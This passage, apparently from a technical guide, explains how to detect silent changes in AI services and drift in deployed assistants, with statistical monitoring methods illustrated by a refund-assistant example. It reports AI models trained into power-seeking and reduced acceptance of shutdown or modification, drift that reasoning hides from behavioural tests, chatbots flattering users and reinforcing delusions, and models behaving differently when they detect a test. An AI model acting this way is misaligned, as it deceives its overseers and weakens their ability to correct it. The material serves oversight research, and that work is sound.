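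Most providers return only the tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, solved this by looking for prompts on which the model is undecided between two tokens. If the scores of the two tokens differ by *d*, then at temperature *T* the model picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

With a tie, *d* is 0 and the model picks each token half the time. Suppose a small update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the shop would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a few answers are enough. If the first token's score had already been 1 higher than the second's, the model would have picked it practically every time at the low temperature before and after the update, and the probe would have missed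 the change.

Finding such ties takes only trial and error. The team sent short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that drew more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on roughly three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. The monitor then used up to five of these prompts with three repeats each. Using one prompt would raise many false alarms, because when two answers are perfectly tied, three repeats agree by chance a quarter of the time. With five prompts, this happens on all of them in only about one in 1,000 checks.

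| Check | Answers needed each time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250, up to 50 tokens long | Often misses the mildest compression |
| Leshin and colleagues | 800, a few tokens long | Slow to notice small changes in settings |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | About 10, one token long | Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned the data |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | 15, one token long | Each model needs its own prompts, and hidden reasoning can defeat the check |

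These checks have found many apparent changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Almost all affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Chauvin and colleagues also used tied tokens to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found changes on 8 of them. One of these changes occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion, according to the company's public changelog.

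An alarm from a small check doesn't show that the system has become worse. In December 2025 the monitor of Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every round in November triggered an alarm, so there was hardly a stable baseline. The shop should treat such an alarm as a reason to run the larger test, and withdraw the assistant only if that test finds a problem.

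Checks on the style of longer texts give a better idea of what changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) could tell older OpenAI models apart by comparing features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. Somebody who gets an alarm can then see which feature changed. As with the shop's indicators, though, testing many features raises the number of false alarms unless the tester makes each test stricter, which also makes it less sensitive.

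A check that raises no alarm is also only limited evidence that the system is unchanged. A provider could recognise a monitor's odd one-letter prompts and keep serving the old model for them. Perhaps more often, the probes don't test the part of the system that has changed.

### What earlier tests caught and missed

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also published how often a version gave a different answer when they repeated a question, 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other, which gives some idea of the noise. OpenAI openly presented these as different versions, so the study showed how much a model can change in three months but not whether providers change models in secret.

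*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name and found that its behaviour had reversed. Another model played a troubled user in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 scenarios that involved conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Research assistants graded each reply for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, and for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion. The graders agreed only moderately, and each condition had only 14 conversations, so the method is better at detecting large shifts like this one than small ones.

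Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website. The older ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, although OpenAI offered that API model for evaluating the website's behaviour. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website showed more harmful behaviour than the API. A shop that sends its probes straight to the provider's API may therefore measure behaviour quite different from that of the assistant its customers use.

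Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 were hard to detect because at first they affected few requests. On 5 August a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. If an outside monitor had sent 100 probes to random servers in the first weeks, there was a 45% chance that none would have reached a faulty one. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first message, so a monitor that asked all its questions in one conversation would probably have reached only faulty servers or none.

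Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. Anthropic explains that the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that privacy rules kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

Repeated questions would not necessarily have caught the problems with Anthropic's coding assistant in spring 2026. One bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning only after a session had been idle for over an hour, which never happens if each test question opens a new conversation. According to Anthropic, an unrelated change to the display also suppressed the bug in most of the sessions engineers used for testing, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Questions sent through the API would have correctly shown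 that the model was unchanged, even while the product built on it was failing.

In that case, records of ordinary work revealed more than the company's tests did. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away, and that it reasoned less. The tasks in such records vary, so a change in what people asked for could explain part of the shift, and Anthropic's account does not confirm every one of her claims. The refund shop should therefore send probes through its own customer chat, from fresh connections, and include some long and interrupted conversations.

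### How many questions the larger test needs

Suppose a cheap check raises an alarm, and the shop wants to know whether the share of wrong refund decisions has risen from 1% to 2%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates before and after, each version must answer about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

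independent questions. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square bracket measures the influence of chance and equals 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01² and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 2,300 questions per version. A rise from 1% to 5% needs only about 280, while a rise from 1% to 1.5% needs about 7,700. With 100 questions per version, the failure rate would have to reach roughly 10% before the shop could count on noticing.

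Paraphrases of a question do not count as independent questions, because their answers tend to be similar. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University found that this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled, the shop would need almost 7,000 answers per version instead of 2,300.

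The shop can reduce the number by pairing, which means giving both versions the same questions and comparing the results question by question. A question that both versions get right or both get wrong shows no difference, so only questions with a changed result add noise. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the new version fails, and *c* the share that only the old version fails. The square bracket then becomes *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)². The next table applies this to the rise from 1% to 2%.

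| How many of the old failures the new version repeats | *b* | *c* | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as expected if the failures are unrelated | 1.98% | 0.98% | About 2,300 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.2% | About 1,090 |
| All | 1% | 0% | About 780 |

Pairing helps most when the same questions are hard for both versions. It helps little when failures are mostly random, because the assistant may fail a question in March and answer it correctly in April without any change to the system. The result applies only to the kinds of question in the probe set, so even a paired test will miss a decline in disputed requests if every question is about a routine return.

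### Calibrating the test

Kaplan checked a behavioural test the way a laboratory checks a scale, by weighing the same object twice, weighing objects of known mass, and recording the smallest difference the scale can detect. The experiments used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

The test measures three kinds of behaviour. Thirty questions on self-interest test whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions is asked in six paraphrases. The remaining 35 probes are harmful requests from a standard benchmark, which the model should refuse. A separate AI model, the judge, labels each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the difference between two versions of the model in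 the percentage of aligned answers, calculated by pairing their answers to the same probe.

Kaplan began with a null test, a comparison of two samples from the same unchanged system. Each version answered every probe twice, so any difference between the two rounds was noise. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. An operator who skips this step might mistake a 3-point drop for a real decline.

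Kaplan next tested changes of known size by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The version trained only on correct answers served as the reference, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points when it answered without reasoning. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they give organisations reason not to assume that a model's safety behaviour will stay the same after fine-tuning on harmless data.

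The judge also makes mistakes, so Kaplan measured its noise separately by having it score the same 600 replies twice. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. A shop with money to spend on its test should therefore spend it on more questions before a better judge. A constant bias in the judge largely cancels out because it affects both versions alike, but the comparison will miss new failures of a kind the judge always overlooks.

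When a test finds no change, its operator still has to state how large a change it could have missed. For this, Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. The table shows this bound for four self-interest comparisons in which the test found no change, and the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time. All figures are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Measured drift | Smallest detectable drift | Bound on "no change" |
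|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful against 0% | −1.2 | 3.2 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful against 0% | −4.7 | 8.0 | ±9.2 |
| Llama, correct medical advice against the original model | −2.2 | 10.8 | ±8.6 |
| Llama, prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | −1.4 | 8.3 | ±6.4 |

If a certificate tolerates a drop of 5 points, only the first comparison supports "holds". The other three should count as "unknown", even though none showed a statistically significant change. The first bound is a little too favourable, because Kaplan measured those two versions on different rented servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The other question sets were less precise. In similar comparisons, the smallest detectable drift was 5 to 11 points for accepting oversight and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests.

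### A drop that the overall score concealed

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven dimensions of behaviour, including self-interest, truthfulness and resistance to pressure from users. When Qwen was trained entirely on harmful advice, its score fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, though the second result was borderline. The overall score alone would not have shown a clear change, because it was only 2.6 points below the reference, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.4.

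Picking the worst of seven results after seeing them all tends to exaggerate it, so Kaplan retested both dimensions with new questions. Self-interest still fell clearly, by 12 points, but the fall in acceptance of oversight was too small to be reliable. This is a strong argument for reporting a profile and for repeating a surprising result on new questions before acting on it.

### How reasoning hid the drift

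The main experiments exposed a larger gap in ordinary testing. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen with and without reasoning switched on. The first two rows of the table give the drift in self-interest in percentage points. The third row gives the shift in the model's internal state as a percentage of the shift that fully harmful training caused.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
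|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading for power-seeking | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the drift grew steadily as that share rose. At 75% harmful, the same model passed the test with reasoning on but scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. A second judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, also detected no change at 75% with reasoning on, partly because 97% of the reference model's answers had the top grade.

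A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, the drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning short. The drop doesn't seem to come from the model plotting in its reasoning and then giving an innocent answer, because fewer than 2% of replies showed that pattern. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning may allow its original safety training to take effect again. The experiments do not settle which is right.

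The reasoning setting is therefore part of the configuration a certificate covers. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding assistant in March 2026 to make it faster, and other operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money. If a model has a hidden drift, such a change could make it appear in the model's behaviour even though the weights are the same. A shop whose provider allows it should test with reasoning on and off, and record how it treats answers that run out of tokens. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded these answers and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift.

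The two tested models are small by current standards, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately. Nobody has shown that reasoning hides drift as completely in the largest models, or that ordinary provider updates produce this kind of drift. The questions also looked like test questions, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Monitors that read the internal state

Someone with access to the weights can look for drift inside the model as well as in its answers. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kaplan used published code by Nghiem and colleagues, who compare the activations behind responses that show a trait, such as power-seeking, with those behind responses that do not. The difference defines a direction, and the monitor measures how far a fine-tuned model has moved along it. In the table above, the internal reading rises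 with the harmful share even where answers given after reasoning show no drift.

The method is sensitive to changes in a model, but a large reading alone does not show whether a change is harmful. Kaplan found that training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its reading for power-seeking without making it behave more selfishly, and that harmful advice shifted the reading only about 50% more. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, an auditor needs a second version of the model with the same amount of harmless training. Kaplan reports that the monitor by Nghiem and colleagues separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three unseen kinds of training data. That is encouraging, but a provider's real update may mix many kinds of data, and an outside auditor will rarely have a harmless version for comparison.

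Internal readings also need error bars that allow for differences between training runs. When Kaplan repeated a fine-tune with the same data and a different random starting point, some readings changed by about 20% of the full shift. Choosing different test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%, so an error bar that reflects only the prompts makes the monitor look far more precise than it is. The readings are taken before the model does any reasoning, so they indicate what it has learned but do not predict what it will answer after thinking.

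The refund shop cannot use such a monitor because it rents its model through an API. Its provider could run one and publish the readings, but customers would have to trust the figures. The shop's best substitute is to test the model with reasoning switched off, since in Kaplan's experiments those answers changed largely in line with the internal readings. At 75% harmful, both had reached 71% of their full shift.

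## Monitoring live use for drift and rising failure rates

A probe set's questions stay fixed, so it cannot show what customers have started to ask. Suppose the shop wrote its probes in January, began selling phones in May, and now receives 800 requests a day about cracked screens. No probe mentions a screen, so the probe results could stay perfect while the assistant misjudges most of these requests. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about tests before release, which mostly take place in controlled settings and leave out the many ways people really use a system.

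In live use, customers, products, policy and model can all change in the same week, so the shop cannot tell from a rise in failures alone which of them caused it. As Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a model can get worse while processor and memory readings stay normal, so technical dashboards rarely help. The shop therefore needs its probes to help find the cause, and a regular review of real requests to check whether the certified claim still holds.

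### Changed requests, changed right answers and more failures

The assistant in the earlier example pays wrongly on 0.1% of routine returns and 2.5% of disputed requests, or 0.34% overall. The table shows how four invented events would affect the assistant.

| Event | Incoming requests | Rate of unauthorised refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Gift returns grow from 5% to 40% of requests in December, in place of other routine returns | Change a lot | Stays at 0.34% |
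| Disputed requests grow from 10% to 40% | Change a lot | Rises to 1.06% |
| The shop cuts its return window from 60 days to 30, but the assistant keeps applying the old rule | Stay the same | Rises to about 5.3% |
| A provider's update makes the assistant more generous | Stay the same | Rises to 2% |

In the first two events, the inputs change but the right answer to any given request stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A monitor that compares this month's requests with last month's would sound an alarm both times, although the December change is harmless.

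The shorter return window is an example of concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. If 5% of requests concern orders between 31 and 60 days old, the assistant now wrongly pays refunds on all of them. Customers still send the same messages, so no statistic computed from the requests changes. A monitor of inputs would also miss the provider's update, which changes neither the requests nor the right answers.

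*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to treat more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the inputs shift but the predictions remain good. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, the mix of patients' ages stays the same but the predictions fail.

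The certified claim is about failures, so only measuring failures can confirm or refute it. That requires knowing the right answer, which researchers call a label, for at least a sample of live requests. The shop can get labels by having staff check randomly chosen decisions against the written policy, as the auditor did for the certificate.

### Why a repeated 5% test goes wrong

Suppose staff review 50 random requests a day and run an ordinary statistical test each evening, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even if nothing is wrong, the shop has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm in its first 30 days. It can expect about 18 in a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

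Testing more often on overlapping data doesn't solve the problem. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) took recorded scores and applied a common industry method, which tests a moving window at the 5% level after every new observation. In streams where nothing had changed, the method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in one dataset and 67% in another. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset raised the alarm before the change happened.

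The shop could make each daily test stricter. To keep the total risk of a false alarm over 30 days within 5%, it would have to raise an alarm only on days with at least four failures among the 50 requests. A system at the 1% limit has a 0.16% chance of such a day. But if the failure rate doubled to 2%, the shop would have only a 42% chance of noticing within the 30 days. Three failures on Monday and three on Tuesday would not raise an alarm, because each evening's test uses only that day's requests.

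### A sequential test for the refund assistant

A sequential test keeps that evidence and lets staff check it after every case. The simplest version compares the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1%, the certified limit, with the hypothesis that it is 2%. The evidence is measured by a number that starts at 1. After each reviewed request, staff multiply this number by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed outcome if the failure rate is 2% divided by its probability if the rate is 1%.

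- An unauthorised refund multiplies the evidence by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.
- A correct decision multiplies it by 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99.

After *n* cases with *k* failures, the evidence is therefore

*E* = 2ᵏ × (0.98 / 0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and the alarm sounds when *E* reaches 20. One failure outweighs about 68 correct decisions. After 500 cases, five failures, the number to expect at a rate of 1%, would leave the evidence at 0.2. Eleven failures would raise it to 14, and twelve would raise it to 29 and trigger the alarm.

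The threshold of 20 limits false alarms for the same reason that nobody can expect to profit from a fair bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and whose money grows and shrinks with the evidence. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average factor per case is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1,

so the game is fair. At any lower failure rate the gambler loses on average. Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching €20. If this happened in more than one game out of 20, the average winnings would exceed the €1 stake, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the monitoring goes on.

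This result is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. A threshold of *c* limits the lifetime risk of a false alarm to 1/*c*. The shop can check the evidence at any time, and as often as it likes, without adding to that risk. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains this for a similar monitor. For the refund test, the actual risk is about 4% rather than 5%, because the failure that triggers the alarm usually pushes the evidence somewhat past 20.

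The same arithmetic can be used to monitor an AI agent during a single task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that updates the evidence after each step the agent takes. E-valuator estimates the two probabilities from past data, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. The refund test avoids this limitation because the shop chooses both rates.

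The cap still depends on staff picking cases at random before they know the outcome, and judging them correctly. If fraudsters push the failure rate to 4% for three days, the alarm may sound even though the average for the quarter stays below 1%. The shop would probably want to know about that, but the certificate should state whether the limit applies to every day or to the average.

### How long the alarm takes

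If the true rate is 2%, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.99) = 0.0039

per case. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, and dividing 3.0 by the unrounded growth rate gives about 765 cases. At 50 reviews a day that is 15 days. With 10,000 requests a day, the assistant makes about 3,000 unauthorised refunds in that time.

This formula leaves out the overshoot past 20, which raises the true average to about 830 cases. Half of individual runs raise an alarm within about 12 days, but roughly one in eight takes longer than 30.

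The next table uses the simple formula to show what the shop can gain by reviewing more cases and what it loses by demanding stronger evidence.

| Threshold | Cap on lifetime false alarms | Cases needed | Delay and wrong refunds at 50 reviews a day | Delay and wrong refunds at 200 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 588 | 12 days, 2,350 | 3 days, 590 |
| 20 | 5% | 765 | 15 days, 3,060 | 4 days, 765 |
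| 100 | 1% | 1,177 | 24 days, 4,710 | 6 days, 1,180 |

Reducing the false-alarm risk from 5% to 1% lengthens the delay by only about half, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold. The number of reviews affects the delay much more, since quadrupling it cuts the delay to a quarter. If a false alarm means closing the refund desk for a day, a shop might sensibly choose the threshold of 100 and pay for extra reviewers.

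The test detects higher failure rates sooner. At a true rate of 5%, it needs about 120 cases, which takes less than three days, though the assistant still makes about 1,200 wrong refunds by then. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar relation for a more general test, in which the expected delay is shorter when the change does more harm.

The test often misses small breaches. Below a failure rate of about 1.44%, the evidence shrinks on average, because the observed failures fit the 1% hypothesis better than the 2% one. An assistant with a true rate of 1.3% violates its certificate, yet there is only about a 40% chance that the alarm ever sounds. The shop can run several tests side by side, for instance 1% against 1.25%, 2% and 5%, and sound the alarm when the average of their evidence reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm still stays within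 5%, because an average of fair bets is also a fair bet. Distinguishing 1.25% from 1% still takes many thousands of cases, and until then the accurate result to report is "unknown".

### When the failures start later

The figure of 765 cases assumes a 2% failure rate from the first day. If the rate instead stays at 1% for 90 days and then doubles, the evidence will typically have shrunk to less than a millionth of its starting value by day 90, because each week at the 1% rate counts in favour of the 1% hypothesis. The evidence has to regain all of that before it can reach 20, so the alarm comes about 87 days after the doubling instead of 15.

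The usual remedy, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is to reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A long good record then no longer delays the alarm. But the gambler gets a fresh euro after every loss and will eventually reach any threshold, so the lifetime cap no longer applies. The shop must instead choose an acceptable average time between false alarms. With resets and a threshold of about 50, the refund test would raise a false alarm roughly once a year at 50 reviews a day, and would detect a doubling in about 16 days, regardless of when it began.

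*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as a problem of detecting change quickly while limiting false alarms. For a certificate that lasts 90 days, a 5% cap on the lifetime chance of a false alarm is easier to explain to outsiders, and the operator can start a new test each week and divide the 5% among the tests. For a service that runs for years, a rate of one false alarm a year is probably a more useful target.

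### Tracking the failure rate directly

The likelihood-ratio test requires the shop to name a bad rate in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this by estimating the failure rate itself. Their method works as follows:

1. From the labelled test before release, calculate an upper confidence bound on the original failure rate.
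2. Choose a tolerance, such as half a percentage point.
3. After each labelled live case, calculate a lower confidence bound on the average failure rate so far, using a formula that stays valid however often anyone looks.
4. Sound the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

A shop with a fixed limit can wait for the lower bound to pass 1%. The method is designed to ignore drift that does not raise the failure rate, such as a December wave of gift returns. It makes no assumption about the kind of drift, but it does assume that cases are independent, that each loss has a maximum size, and that labels arrive for a representative share of cases. Counting failures satisfies the maximum-size assumption, but tracking the money lost would violate it if a single refund could be of any amount.

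Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They fed it clean or distorted images in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10%, and repeated each setting 50 times. Clean images did not raise the tracked error. Of the distortions, only moving the digit to one side was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. In a second experiment, with photographs in three densities of fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced performance. Both results support measuring failures, because judging by how much the images had changed would have raised concern about the wrong ones.

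Averaging over the whole period has the same problem as the likelihood-ratio test. If the assistant fails on 0.3% of requests for 100 days and on 2% afterwards, the running average passes 1% only after another 70 days, even with perfect measurement. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe avoiding this by starting a new test at every time point and responding to the first one that raises an alarm. As with resets, this replaces the lifetime cap with a minimum average time between false alarms.

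### Betting on strange cases

The WATCH method of Prinster and colleagues scores how strange each new case is, for example by the distance between the model's prediction and the right answer, and ranks it among earlier cases. The rank, called a conformal *p*-value, is roughly the share of cases at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

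The monitor then multiplies the evidence by a factor that acts as a bet on unusual cases, such as 1 + (0.5 − *p*). A strange case at *p* = 0.1 multiplies the evidence by 1.4, while an unremarkable one at *p* = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is 1 as long as nothing changes, and Ville's inequality applies again. Statisticians call the resulting series of evidence values a conformal test martingale, where a martingale is a gambler's running total in a fair game.

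An ordinary martingale of this kind also reacts to harmless drift. WATCH therefore gives more weight to old cases that resemble the current ones, so a moderate change in the inputs no longer makes new cases look strange. A second monitor checks only the inputs. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to compensate. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and right answers has probably changed. For the shop, this would help distinguish a surge in unfamiliar requests from a forgotten policy update.

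Prinster and colleagues compared its speed with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods on three datasets with an artificial concept shift. The table gives the average number of cases before the alarm. The first two columns compare tests whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is capped at 1%. The last two compare versions that restart, with an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms.

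| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime cap | Tracked risk, lifetime cap | WATCH, restarting | Tracked risk, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime cap, WATCH is three to five times as fast as the other method. When both methods restart, most of this advantage disappears, and on the bicycle data they are equally fast. WATCH also tests for something different, which is whether the cases have become unusual in a way that the weights do not explain. This can be easier to detect than a failure rate above a chosen limit. An operator who wants to know whether a certificate still holds would therefore have to count failures after a WATCH alarm.

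When the patient mix in the medical spending data changed harmlessly, the ordinary martingale raised alarms, while WATCH used its weights to adapt and raised none. WATCH relies on a good estimate of how the input mix has changed, and on labels for the new cases. Its theory also needs a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. Versions one to four of the paper omitted this condition, and the researchers added it after a review with an AI model exposed the gap. They say the experiments are unaffected. The researchers tested small networks on tables and images, and leave language models and agents to future work.

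### Monitoring without right answers

Labels often come too late for either method. A bank waits months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a doctor may wait as long to confirm a diagnosis. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that many monitors therefore use the inputs alone. These monitors can support conclusions about failures only with an extra assumption in place of the missing labels.

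In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors. They use old labelled cases to choose a cut-off for this prediction, then track the share of live cases that exceed it. An alarm sounds when that share rises clearly above its earlier level.

The second model can be quite inaccurate. In tests on house prices, bicycle demand, credit and health data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. The cut-off still caught between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors. On the original data, fewer than 20% of the flagged cases were false alarms. After the researchers shifted the data, that share almost always stayed below 25% but sometimes reached 40%.

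The false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases wrongly flagged as errors do not become more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations, but they created drift by restoring groups of cases they had removed from the training data. Concept shift is much harder to detect with this method. After the shop shortens its return window, the error predictor receives the same requests as before and flags the same share of them, even though the failure rate has risen to 5%.

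*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) makes another assumption, that only the frequency of each class changes. For the shop, this would mean that fraudulent requests become more common but look the same as earlier ones. That may hold for a few weeks, but fraudsters will change a story once it stops working, and the method's assumption will then no longer hold.

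| Method | Needs labels | Main assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test | Yes | Random, correctly reviewed cases | Rates just above the limit |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | Independent cases, bounded losses | A late change, unless the test restarts |
| Prinster and colleagues | Yes | A good estimate of the changed input mix | Failures that do not make cases look strange |
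| Amoukou and colleagues | Only old ones | False flags do not become more common | Changed right answers |
| Input monitor | No | Harmful drift changes the inputs | Changed right answers, changed behaviour |

For the refund assistant, I would rely on labels and use the other signals to decide where extra reviews are needed. Labelling fifty decisions a day is a modest amount of work, and no assumption about the inputs can replace it.

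### Late and missing labels

Complaints can reveal valid refunds that the assistant refused, but customers who receive money by mistake seldom write in. If the shop saved reviewing time by taking the monitor's labels from complaints, the monitor could show almost no unauthorised refunds while the shop lost thousands of euros a day.

Some labels come from routine work, for example when the accounts department reconciles payments after 30 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test keeps its false-alarm guarantee with such delayed batches, provided the delay does not affect which cases enter the test. If simple cases come back after a week and disputed ones after two months, the first results will look too good. The shop can avoid this by drawing its sample in advance and adding the results in the original order, but it must then wait for the slowest case.

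The waiting time also delays the alarm. With a 30-day wait, the refund test would raise the alarm after about 45 days instead of 15, and there would be 9,000 wrong refunds by then instead of 3,000.

### When an AI model does the reviewing

Many operators have an AI judge label live cases. It can read every request, but its errors upset the arithmetic when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of unauthorised refunds and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. At a true failure rate of 1%, it reports

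0.8 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.79%.

More than half of its reports are mistakes. If the shop fed them into the sequential test at 50 cases a day, the alarm would sound after about 25 days, even though the assistant was still within its limit.

It works better if staff check every flagged case and count only the confirmed failures. The judge's misses can then only lower the count, so the 5% cap holds again. The misses also slow the test, because a true rate of 2% now looks like 1.6%, and the alarm needs about 2,720 cases instead of 765. But the judge can read far more requests than staff can. If it reads 2,000 a day, staff check between 36 and 52 flagged cases a day, about as many as before, and the shop notices the doubling in a day and a half.

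This depends on the judge detecting new kinds of failure about as well as old ones. If it still applies the old return window after a change, it will approve the same wrong refunds as the assistant. Staff should therefore also review a small random sample of cases that the judge did not flag. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that formally combine the two sources, using predictions for every case and a smaller number of true labels to correct them.

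The judge can also change without notice, since it is usually a rented model too. Li proposes to detect this with anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled cases that the current judge scores repeatedly. Changes in the assistant don't affect these old cases, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. If the anchor check raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon enough after it, the operator should suspect the judge first.

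Li tested this on recorded scores for chatbot answers and text summaries, using 200 anchors and rescoring one after every fifth live case. When a stricter scoring prompt replaced the judge's original one, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in every run on the summaries. With only 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20th case, the anchor scores were too slow to show a change in the judge. In a related test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, this smaller setup wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers.

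The main monitor also had weaknesses. When the product really got worse, Li's preferred set-up detected it in 56 of 60 runs on the summaries but only 41 of 60 on the chatbot answers. The set-up cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every case. The shop could use 200 past refund decisions as anchors, but it would have to relabel them after each policy change.

### Watching many indicators at once

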